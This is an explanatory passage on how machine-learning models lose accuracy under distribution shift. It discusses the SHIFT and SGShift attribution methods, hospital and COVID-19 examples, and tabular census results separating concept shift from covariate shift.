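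Singh and colleagues tried SHIFT on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. In a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients, accuracy fell by 15.4 points. SHIFT's leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the hospitals had extracted this number differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any group. A drop that might have looked like overfitting to the first hospital's patients came at least partly from a data-processing mismatch.

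SHIFT's explanations need this kind of check because SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation when the data don't rule it out, and a small dataset rules out very few variables.

SGShift, the method in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, searches for features whose relation to the label has changed. It keeps the old model's output h(x) and learns a correction from labelled new data:

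corrected output = h(x) + Σ δⱼxⱼ

Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty λ Σ|δⱼ|, which pushes most of the coefficients δⱼ to zero. The features with nonzero coefficients are the candidates. One version adds a synthetic copy of each feature that has no direct relation to the label, and selects a feature only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

When the researchers applied this version to models of COVID-19 hospitalisation trained before the Omicron variant, the top feature was respiratory failure, with a negative coefficient. This means it was a weaker sign of hospitalisation than before, which agrees with medical evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease than the previous variant. The models had learned a relation that was real at the time but later changed.

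If the old model never fitted some kinds of patient well and those patients become more common, a correction will improve its predictions even though no relation has changed. Another version of SGShift tries to allow for this by fitting a shared correction to both datasets, so that only the additional correction for the new data counts as concept shift.

### How often concept shift dominates

The main evidence that concept shift causes most real accuracy drops comes from tabular census and traffic data. Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to 169 pairs of old and new datasets in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. Concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, according to their results section, though their introduction gives 80%. The table shows seven examples, each with the drop for one well-tuned model. The last column is the R² of a straight-line fit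 between old and new accuracy across 22 algorithms, each with many settings.

| Task and shift | Drop (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² of line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
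| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The line fits well only in the last two rows, where covariate shift dominates. Effective robustness, which measures a model's distance from such a line, would therefore mean little for most of these shifts. Concept shift is still the most common kind in an expanded version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), which covers eight datasets and 172 pairs.

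These results may not carry over to images or text. Liu and colleagues suggest that tables often lack variables that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. So an unexplained drop in performance is weaker evidence of a narrow assumption for an income model than for an image classifier whose labels people have checked. Medical images can be more like tables, because a laboratory test may supply a label that the image alone doesn't determine.

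The tests of SGShift support the same conclusion, but less strongly than they seem to. In three healthcare datasets, reweighting the old data to match the new inputs recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, while a correction using less than a third of the features recovered 90%. The researchers conclude that covariate shift alone cannot explain the drops, but they also say that reweighting probably did badly because the samples were too small. If so, its failure is weak evidence about how much of the loss came from covariate shift.
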